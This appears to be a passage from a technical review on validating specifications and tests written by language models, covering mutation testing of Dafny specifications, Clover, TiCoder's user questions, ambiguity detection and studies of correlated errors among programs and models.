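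Killing every mutant doesn't prove that the checks are good. Small changes to a specification mostly alter requirements that are already in it, so killing them is little evidence that the checks would detect a missing one. It also doesn't show that the checks are correct. Suppose the specification for Lahiri's request and the example [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4] are both based on the same misreading of the request. The example would still kill a mutant that removes every occurrence of a repeated number, and this would count as a success even though the mutant is the version the user wants.

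### Testing the specification with mutants of the program

Researchers can test a specification without any model-written checks by changing the program. If a faulty version still verifies, the specification doesn't rule out the fault. Silva and colleagues recount how researchers did this with IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its code handled each repeated request only once, but its specification didn't require that. The researchers removed this protection with a small patch, and the system still verified.

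*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated the search with 40 kinds of change to Dafny code. Amaral ran it on 794 real-world programs and found five weak specifications by examining some of the surviving mutants by hand. The manual check was necessary because many surviving mutants behave exactly like the original program, so a correct specification would allow them too.

DafnyCert removes much of this manual work by running the original and the mutant on the same inputs. If both verify and their outputs differ on some valid input, the specification provably allows both outputs for that input. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which the benchmark had labeled strong, required only that the result be at least 0. A mutant that always returns 0 also verifies, but the original returns 462 when given a single rung at height 463 and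 a maximum step of 1.

To show the opposite, the tool calls the method twice with the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. As in a static test, Dafny ignores the method's body, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output. Silva and colleagues settled the question automatically for 91.3% of 3,910 methods. Their results contradicted 20 of the 218 hand-assigned labels. In 19 of those cases, the label was "strong" but the specification allowed several outputs.

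Neither result shows whether the specification matches the intent. Several outputs may be fine if the task is to return any shortest route, and a specification that allows only one output may require the wrong one. But knowing that only one output is possible simplifies the remaining checks, because any error must then be a wrong output for some input. Positive examples with correct outputs can expose that error, and negative examples for the same inputs add nothing.

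### Clover, an acceptance rule built on agreement

If every comparison has a real chance of failing, agreement can serve as a rule for accepting programs. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested such a rule on Dafny programs that each came with a formal specification and an English description, or docstring. Clover accepts a program only if it passes six checks. In the first, Dafny must prove that the code meets the specification. For the other five, GPT-4 rewrites each of the three parts from each of the others, and Clover compares the result with the original. The specification is not rewritten from the code because the proof covers that step. Dafny must prove that the original and rewritten specifications are equivalent, the two versions of the code must give the same outputs on five inputs, and GPT-4 must judge that the two docstrings have the same meaning.

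The test set, CloverBench, had 60 correct textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. All 240 variants still passed Dafny's proof. With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%), and with ten attempts, any one of which could succeed, it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the faulty variants in either case. The individual checks did very different amounts of the work, as these results with ten attempts show:

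| Check | Correct programs accepted, of 60 | Rejected when only the specification was weakened, of 60 | Rejected when specification and text were both weakened, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification → code | 57 | 16 | 21 |
| Text → specification | 53 | 60 | 30 |
| Specification → text | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Code → text | 60 | 0 | 43 |
| Text → code | 56 | 4 | 18 |
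| All six | 52 | 60 | 60 |

When only the specification was wrong, writing a new one from the text and comparing the two with a proof caught every case. This check also rejected more correct programs than any other, often because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax. Generating code from the specification caught far fewer of the wrong specifications, because GPT-4 often wrote the right program even when the specification didn't fully require it. GPT-4 was lenient when judging English text, and often overlooked added or missing information.

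The last column is the closest the benchmark comes to a shared error. There, the specification and the text had both lost the same requirement, but the code still met it, so the most effective check was the one that described the code in English and compared that description with the text. If a model had written all three parts from the same misreading, the code wouldn't have revealed the error. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case missing from all three parts, though they hadn't seen this happen in their experiments.

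Their mathematical model of a single rewriting check makes the same limit explicit. Take two parts that do not match, such as a text and a wrong specification. The chance that the check accepts them is at most:

> c₀ + (1 − c₀)·(q·u + 1 − q)

Here c₀ is the chance that GPT-4's most likely rewriting matches the wrong part. The small number u is an upper bound on its chance of matching the wrong part by luck, and q is the share of cases in which that bound holds. If u is near 0 and q is near 1, the result is about c₀. More attempts don't reduce c₀, and the argument for Clover assumes that c₀ is close to 0.

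Sun and colleagues didn't extend this calculation to all six checks, because the checks aren't independent. Multiplying the checks' acceptance rates for correct programs, with one attempt each, gives 59%, but 75% of them passed all six, because easy programs tended to pass every check.

Two smaller tests used errors that nobody had planted. In one, GPT-4 wrote both the code and the specification from the text, with 20 tries per program. At least one try was correct for 41 of the 60 programs, and Clover accepted a correct try for 39 of those 41. It never accepted an incorrect try. The other test used 33 programs from an existing collection. Clover rejected 9, of which 6 were wrong, and the 24 it accepted were all correct. A rejection therefore raised the chance of an error from 18% to 67%. This is about what the calculation above gives for a starting rate near 20–30%.

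All of these tests used textbook programs, each a single method with a text precise enough to determine every output. GPT-4 had probably seen similar programs in training. None of the 240 faulty variants was accepted. If the variants were independent, that would suggest a true acceptance rate below about 1%, but they were four variants of each of 60 programs, so the evidence is weaker.

Amster and colleagues later found another weakness in the benchmark. All of CloverBench's correct programs were untouched originals, so a judge could have accepted every one just by recognizing that nobody had edited them. The researchers added 118 specifications that they had rewritten without changing the meaning, and used Dafny to prove each one equivalent to the original. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown the text and specification together, it rejected 20% of the correct specifications in this harder set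 and missed a quarter of the cases in which the text had been changed. When it first translated the specification into English without seeing the text, its overall score, averaged over correct and faulty cases, rose from 84.0% to 93.1%.

This tested one comparison, not Clover's full rule, so it doesn't show how many of the rewritten programs would pass all six checks. It also leaves out the variants in which the specification and text had lost the same requirement. The two often still agree in those variants, so Amster and colleagues couldn't automatically label them as matching or mismatched, and left labeling them by hand to future work.

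## Asking a person to settle a disagreement

When a request can be read in two ways, somebody has to ask the user which one she wants. Most tools show her a concrete case, such as an input with an output, and ask whether it is right.

### Why a case is easier to judge than a formula

A person judging a case has to consider only one situation, but to judge a formula they have to think about every input it covers and notice anything it fails to require. Expert reviewers read GPT-4's specification for the elements common to two lists and labeled it strong, although it allows an empty result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which hardly anyone would approve if they saw it.

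Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, make the same argument about temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. They say that checking a formula by reading it can be as hard as writing it, and that it is often easier to judge a single trace, a step-by-step record of what the system does. They didn't test this claim on people, but one user study offers some informal support. Participants who had seen no examples struggled to ask about an unclear task until they made up an example. One asked whether the numbers 1, 2, 4, 1 would give 1 × 2 × 4.

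### Choosing the most useful case

A question separates the candidate specifications only if they disagree about the case. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score possible questions about candidate programs, and the same formula works for specifications. If a candidates accept the case and b reject it, then:

> score = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

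A score of 1 means either answer removes half the candidates. A score of 0 means all the candidates agree, so the expected answer removes none.

Suppose a tool has three candidate specifications for Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, and can ask about either of two inputs:

| Candidate specification | Output for [1, 1, 2] | Output for [1, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
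| Keep the last copy of each number | [1, 2] | [2, 1] |
| Remove every copy of a repeated number | [2] | [2] |

The question "Should [1, 1, 2] become [1, 2]?" scores 1/2, because two candidates accept the pair and one rejects it. If the user says no, only the last candidate remains. If she says yes, two remain and the tool has to ask again. The question "Should [1, 2, 1] become [1, 2]?" also scores 1/2, but a yes leaves one candidate and a no leaves two.

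The inputs [1, 2, 1] and [1, 1, 2] are equally good for a yes-or-no question. But if the user can pick the right output from a list, [1, 2, 1] is clearly better. Each candidate gives a different output for it, so one answer always settles the disagreement. With [1, 1, 2], the user may pick [1, 2], which doesn't show whether she wants to keep the first or last copy of 1.

Dividing the candidates evenly matters more when there are many of them. Ten yes-or-no questions can reduce 1,000 candidates to one if each removes half, while removing one at a time can take 999 questions. An even split isn't always possible. Mendoza and colleagues point out that if no two candidates allow the same trace, a "no" answer removes at most one candidate.

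### How TiCoder works

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, uses such questions to choose between programs. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced it. The user provides a function's name, parameters and English description, and the system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output.
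2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
5. A yes removes the programs that fail the test, and a no removes those that pass it. "Undefined" removes nothing.
6. After a set number of questions, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many generated tests they pass.

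Lahiri gives an example for the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." The user approves [2, 3] as the result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. This rejection rules out the programs that keep repeated elements.

A person answers "undefined" when the function doesn't have to handle the input, such as −4 for a square root. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a task where the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference program divides by zero on an empty list, so the answer was "undefined" and the question removed no programs. This answer would be more useful for checking a specification, because it would show that the precondition should exclude the empty list.

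### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri later describes them all as professional developers. Each participant had up to 15 minutes for each of three short Python tasks. GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs per task, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say whether any of the programs was correct and, if so, which.

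Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five programs and no tests. The second first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass. The third showed only the inputs of the same two tests and asked for the outputs. The second and third then removed programs that conflicted with the answers.

| | No tests | Judge each test | Supply each output |
|---|---|---|---|
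| Correct evaluation of the programs | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time, including the tests | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Self-reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both groups with tests reported a significantly lower mental load. The differences in time were not significant, so answering the questions didn't seem to slow people down.

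The improvement may have had several causes. Participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to compare, and the tests also gave them a starting point for trying those programs out. The researchers had chosen tests that would catch one or two of the faulty programs. In ordinary use, some generated tests would catch none.

### How much each question helped in simulation

For a larger test, Fakhoury and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. Each model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. The benchmark's reference program answered the questions in place of a user, so the answers always matched the benchmark. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct when the questions had yes-or-no answers. The "no questions" column gives the chance that a single program from the model was correct.

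| Model and benchmark | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | At least one correct program in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.4% | 15.3% | 19.3% | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 62.7% | 74.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.7% | 87.4% |

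For GPT-4, one question raised the HumanEval score by 15 points, and four more added only about 3. Some of the initial gain may come from ranking the programs by the tests they pass, which needs no user. The weaker models kept improving with more questions. Scores cannot exceed those in the last column, because TiCoder only chooses among programs the model has already written.

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 points within five questions. The average gain calculated from the results for individual models is only about 33.5 points, even when the simulated user also supplied the right output after rejecting a test. All the models are now old. If newer models get more of these exercises right on the first try, asking questions can improve their results less.

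The study also tried putting the benchmark's tests in the prompt instead of asking the user a question. On HumanEval, GPT-4 reached 65.3% with one test in the prompt and 70.4% with all of them, compared with 76.1% after one TiCoder question. So when a user has approved a case, a tool should run it against the candidates rather than rely on the model to follow it.

### What carries over to specifications

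The user study measured how well people judged code, not specifications. Its result probably applies in part to specifications, because the questions would look the same. A user can say whether [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1 is right without knowing whether a program or a formula produced it, and a tool can use the answer to remove formulas as easily as programs.

In the last step of the study, participants read the remaining programs and could run them. Most people can't do the same with formulas. A tool for specifications would therefore have to keep prompting the user until only equivalent candidates were left, or show more cases where the remaining candidates differ.

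The participants also worked from someone else's request, and the benchmark determined the right answers. A person with her own request knows what she wants, so the questions should be easier to answer. But she may not have thought about the edge cases, and real systems have longer inputs and more complicated states than these exercises.

### Questions about assertions and traces

Other researchers have applied the idea directly to specifications, so far with simulated users. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which translates English statements about Java methods into executable assertions. A language model proposes several translations, and Monty discards those that seem to match the English poorly. It then tests the rest on the method's code and keeps the best assertion that the code satisfies and the best one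 that fails. Keeping only the assertion that the code satisfies would mean assuming that the code is correct, which is a mistake when the purpose is to find bugs.

If both assertions are plausible, Monty looks for a case where they differ. For example, one English statement was that inserting an element into a list at a valid index puts that element at that index. The two leading translations differed only when the element was null, Java's value for "no object", because one of them crashed on it. The user therefore only has to decide what should happen when somebody inserts null.

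With a 32-billion-parameter model, Monty raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. These gains are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the questions contributed.

Mendoza and colleagues work with requirements for safety-critical systems, such as ventilators and autopilots. In one requirement, exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup", which doesn't make clear when the pull-up must start or how long it must last. A trace where the pull-up starts one step after the limit is exceeded satisfies "at the next step" and "eventually", but not "immediately", so a person's verdict on it rules out at least one reading. Their tool, ARTEMIS, needed three such traces to choose among nine candidates for this phrase.

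ARTEMIS breaks each requirement into phrases and asks about one phrase at a time, so its traces contain only about three variables on average. It also looks for traces that divide the candidates evenly, whereas an older tool, LTLTalk, separates one pair at a time. Requirements needed at most 11 traces with ARTEMIS and at most 93 with LTLTalk. The average reduction was only a factor of 1.74, because many requirements had few candidates.

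For about 14% of the requirements, the language model produced no plausible specification in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added expert-written specifications to the candidates before counting traces, so the counts assume that the candidates include a good one. Without one, the user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong specification.

### Finding ambiguous text

A tool can also look for ambiguity before anyone complains about a specification. It asks a model to formalize the same text several times and uses a solver to group the equivalent results. More than one large group suggests that the text can be read in several ways, although the formalizations in one group may all contain the same error.

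Problem 154 of HumanEval shows how easily this can miss an ambiguity. The function takes two words and must return whether the second word, or any of its rotations, occurs inside the first. (The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab".) The problem text doesn't specify the result when the second word is empty. Programming languages usually treat the empty string as part of every string, so the answer would be True, which is also what the benchmark's reference solution returns. But someone thinking of everyday words could reasonably expect False.

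Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 formalizations, of which 22 were valid. Thirteen formed a group that required True for "abc" and an empty second word, two formed a group that required False, and the other seven all differed from one another. Anyone who accepted the most common answer would have had little reason to notice the question of what the result should be when the second word is empty. A tool that compared five of the 22 at random would have had a 59% chance of picking neither member of the smaller group.

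The ambiguity showed up when the model wrote the specification in two specially constructed formal languages. For "abc" and an empty word, eight of ten formalizations in one language required False, while all ten in the other required True. The model was fairly consistent within each language, so its consistency didn't settle what the text meant. But the disagreement produced a question that a user can answer in a few seconds: should this input give True?

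Dai and colleagues add that HumanEval/154 was also one of 20 tasks that every model identified as ambiguous in the experiment on SpecFix, a system for repairing ambiguous task descriptions.

### Cases taken from the specification

In the Alloy study by Cunha and Macedo, a language model reads the text and writes both a case and a verdict. A tool can also take the case from the specification and ask a person for the verdict:

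| | Case from the text | Case from the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the case | A language model | A solver |
| Who decides whether it is right | A language model | A person |
| Can run without a person | Yes | No |
| Main risk | The model misreads the text | The person sees an uninformative case or answers wrongly |

For the too-weak formula in the running example, the solver might return [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1. A user who sees that this answer is wrong has found the error without relying on a model's reading of the text. But the formula also allows [1, 2, 3] → −1, which is correct, and a solver could return many such cases before a wrong one. Mendoza and colleagues see a similar limitation in FRET, a requirements tool that shows traces of a single specification and so doesn't directly separate the candidates.

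A better query searches for one input with two different outputs that the specification allows. For the too-weak formula, the solver could find [1, 0] with outputs 1 and −1, and the user can say whether both are acceptable. If the solver finds a valid input with no allowed output, the tool can prompt the user for the correct one. The tool can also choose a case where the specification conflicts with a model-written check, then hide the model's verdict and let the user decide.

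Kiro, a commercial coding tool from Amazon, already turns problems in requirements into questions for the user. Its *Requirements analysis* describes how language models translate the requirements into logic and a solver looks for contradictions, gaps and ambiguities. The user sees each finding as a question with two options and doesn't have to read any formulas. She can also let a language model choose the answer, which saves time, but when the text fits both readings, the model's choice is only a guess at what she wants.

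### Wrong answers, too many questions and missing questions

People can approve an answer without working it out. One task in the TiCoder user study asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the test had shown it.

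In another task, though, both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who judged them rejected them. One test counted "Hello_world" as two lowercase words joined by an underscore. So people can catch an obvious mistake, but their approval is weaker evidence when the wrong answer looks plausible. Asking users for the expected output before showing them the model's answer would reveal more of these mistakes, but users would have to do more work and would make more slips.

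In TiCoder, one wrong answer from the user removes every correct program, and later answers can't restore them. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a question. It would also help to keep the removed programs and return to an earlier question if no program fits all the user's answers.

People probably also answer less carefully after many questions. The user study had only two tests per task, too few to show when this starts. The ventilator benchmark used by Mendoza and colleagues has 121 requirements, so even five traces for each would mean 605 judgments. It makes sense to ask first about requirements where a mistake would be serious, and to stop early on the others if the answers no longer change much.

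A tool that looks for disagreements never shows the user a case on which all the candidates agree, and this is its most serious gap. If every candidate for Lahiri's request keeps one copy of each number, then [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4] scores 0, and a user who wants [1, 3, 4] never sees that example. A tool can reserve a few questions for cases like this, chosen from a list of edge cases or from inputs the user considers important. For this request, one question about any list with a repeated number would be enough.

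## When the same model writes the specification and the checks

When a model makes the same mistake about the intent in both the specification and a check, the two agree and the check doesn't reveal the error. A wrong specification can also pass because no check covers the faulty case, which better-chosen examples can fix. But when the error is shared, an example can cover the faulty case and still have the wrong expected answer.

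### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared errors is training. A model that has learned to count positions from 0 may do so in both the specification and the examples, even if positions in the request start at 1. Different models learn from much of the same text, so switching to another model may not remove the error.

Ambiguous wording can also lead people and models to make the same errors. GPT-5 and many students misread "colleagues" in the same way, so even a specification written by a person can share an error with a model's checks.

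An error can also spread directly if the model sees the specification while writing the checks. A model given the too-weak formula from the running example might write the check "the result is −1 or the position of a drop". Every correct answer passes this check, so it looks fine, but it has the same gap as the formula. The model might have written a better check if it had seen only the request. Errors can spread from the examples to the specification too, if a model sees the examples first.

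### What a shared error does to the estimate

The earlier illustration of Bayes' rule assumed that 300 of 1,000 specifications were wrong. The checks caught 90% of the wrong ones and raised false alarms on 114 of the 700 correct ones. Now suppose that a share s of the wrong specifications rest on a misreading that the checks repeat. The checks can't catch those, so the detection rate falls from d to:

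> d′ = (1 − s) · d

If s is a quarter, d′ is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%. Of the 300 wrong specifications, 75 pass because of the shared misreading, and so do about 22 of the other 225 because the checks miss their errors. Since 586 correct ones also pass, a specification that passes every check has a 14% chance of being wrong, up from 5%.

| Wrong specifications with a shared error | Detection rate | Wrong, given a disagreement | Wrong, given no disagreement |
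|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 5% |
| A quarter | 68% | 64% | 14% |
| Half | 45% | 54% | 22% |
| Three quarters | 23% | 37% | 28% |

More examples of the same kind help very little. Even if they caught every other wrong specification, the 75 that share an error with the examples would still pass, and a specification that passed would have an 11% chance of being wrong.

The false-alarm rate would probably fall too, because a model that misreads a requirement the same way in both the specification and the checks can't raise a false alarm about it. This hardly changes the result, since even with no false alarms the 14% would become 12%. But it means that finding few disagreements isn't necessarily a good sign when one model wrote both.

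The quarter is only an assumption. Studies of programs, tests and exam questions give some idea of how often errors coincide, though none measures s directly.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write a program for the same task without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. The very high reliability expected of the method depends on that independence.

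*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students received 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

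Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.0007. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Each common fault that the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities, so being taught in the same classroom doesn't explain these faults.

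About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle formed at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. If they were right, two people can make the same mistake from a clear text because part of the task is hard.

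The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing. They said their own study, which used stricter methods, had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided, but programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs that had also rejected independence. This seems a good answer on the specific question of independence, although all these experiments used students and small programs.

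Neither paper claims that redundancy is useless. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual rates would have given a much lower group rate, about 0.000001.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents running 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

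Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of the common failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They used the same document as the original study, so the two studies' accounts of its clarity seem to conflict.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

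That last comparison is the closest to the present case because it separates the mistakes one model repeats from the mistakes that different models share. Using different models helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. The problems had precise descriptions and a single correct behavior, so ambiguous wording can't explain much of the shortfall. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the code by hand and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

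*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compares programs that people and language models wrote for three tasks. Within each group, programs failed together more often than chance would predict, though somewhat less often among the models' programs. Pairing a person's program with a model's worked well because the two tended to fail on different tests. So a model's checks probably share fewer errors with a specification a person wrote than with one a model wrote.

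### Tests written after faulty code

All these programs were written separately. When one model writes a program and then its tests, it can usually see the program. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this.

The researchers used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The tasks came from HumanEval+, the introductory exercises in MBPP, and BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks often need external libraries. The models wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers kept those that ran normally but gave a wrong output on at least one benchmark test, then discarded any that failed more than half of the tests. From the rest, they chose the program for each task that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were hard to find.

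The models then wrote tests under different conditions. In the simplest, a model saw only the task description in a new conversation. In others, it saw the description with the faulty program, or the program alone. Another condition imitated an ordinary coding session by presenting the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer to the request, after which the user asked for tests. Models could repair tests that didn't compile, but received no other feedback.

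A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the coding session.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was when the model had access to the code, compared with the description alone:

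| Model | Code in the prompt | Code earlier in the conversation | Code in the prompt, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason through the expected behavior before writing the tests, didn't help. Neither did asking it to summarize the code first or to question its own tests afterwards. Once the code was in the prompt, removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average, which was not significant.

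Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests with the self-questioning prompt than from the description alone (7,789 compared with 4,374), but they found fewer faults. Both sets of tests ran about the same amount of the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test's input made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, even if the test expected the wrong result. Tests written from the description often scored lowest on this measure, although they detected the most faults. Models that saw the code probably often chose inputs that exposed the fault, then copied the faulty output as the expected answer. The study didn't check the expected outputs directly, so this explanation is an inference.

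Hiding the code still helped when the descriptions were vague. The researchers repeated the MBPP experiment with three kinds of weakened description, and tests written from these alone detected about 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

Even without seeing the code, the models caught only 25% of the faults. Some of the misses may be shared errors, since models had made the mistakes in the first place. But the researchers deliberately chose faults that few tests expose, and they did not compare them with equally hard faults made by people. The 25% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model repeats its own misreading. The drop to 14% when the models saw the code is more informative, because it compares results on the same faults.

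The study concerns programs and tests, and the size of the effect may differ for specifications. A specification is usually shorter than a program and states its requirement directly, which could make a mistake easier to copy or easier to notice. The basic risk is the same, though, because the model can take its expected answer from the program or specification it is supposed to test. If showing the model the specification reduced detection in the same proportion, from 25 to 14, the 68% in the illustration would fall to 38%. A specification that passed every check would then have a 24% chance of being wrong, not much better than the 30% before any checks.

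### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Hiding the specification doesn't remove errors that come from training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
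|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models went with more agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and information on architecture wasn't consistently available.

More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after allowing for these features. On Helm, the estimates imply that agreement rises by 13.5 points if both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, far more than the effect of a shared developer. On HuggingFace, the increase is 5 points. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore agree on their errors more often than two weaker models from the same company. This is no reason to choose a weaker model,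 because the more accurate ones make fewer errors in total.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grading model overstated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same provider or with the same architecture as the grading model.

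Two studies from 2026 find similar patterns on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Newer results give less reason to expect that changing providers will help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) similarly finds no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families when they make rough numerical estimates. But both studies concern tasks quite unlike writing formulas, and using different models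 did help in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues.

None of these percentages can be used as a value for s. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and its author may have designed one to be tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures two models' agreement against how often other models choose each wrong answer. A formula can be wrong in many more ways, so two wrong formulas have more chances to differ.

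When models agree on a "wrong" answer, the answer key is sometimes at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. So when many models contradict a specification in the same way, the specification is worth rechecking, even if an expert wrote it.

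### Why more samples don't solve the problem

A common way to reduce random errors is to ask a model many times and keep the most frequent answer. This works when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In the running example, 8 of the 30 specifications that Dai and colleagues collected were equivalent to the too-weak formula and 5 were correct, so a vote chose the too-weak formula.

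More samples would only make this outcome more certain. Suppose the model really does produce the too-weak formula 8 times in 30 and the correct one 5 times in 30:

| Samples | Approximate chance that the correct formula gets more votes than the too-weak one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.3% |

Looking for two samples that agree has the same problem. Eight copies of the too-weak formula make 28 agreeing pairs, while five copies of the correct one make only 10. On this task, 28 of the 38 agreeing pairs, or 74%, are wrong.

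Voting does better than this on average. With Qwen3.6-Flash in thinking mode on HumanEval+, an average of 31% of all sampled specifications were correct, compared with 43% of those chosen by vote. But Dai and colleagues also found that voting selected a specification for 73% of the HumanEval+ tasks, although only 39% of the tasks had a correct one among the initial samples. By that estimate, voting must have selected a wrong specification for at least a third of all tasks.

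In extreme cases, a model repeats the same wrong answer almost every time. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages that contained the answers. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. The missing passages make the test artificial, but it shows that a very consistent answer can still be a guess. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were usually highly confident when they chose the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, though the sample was small.

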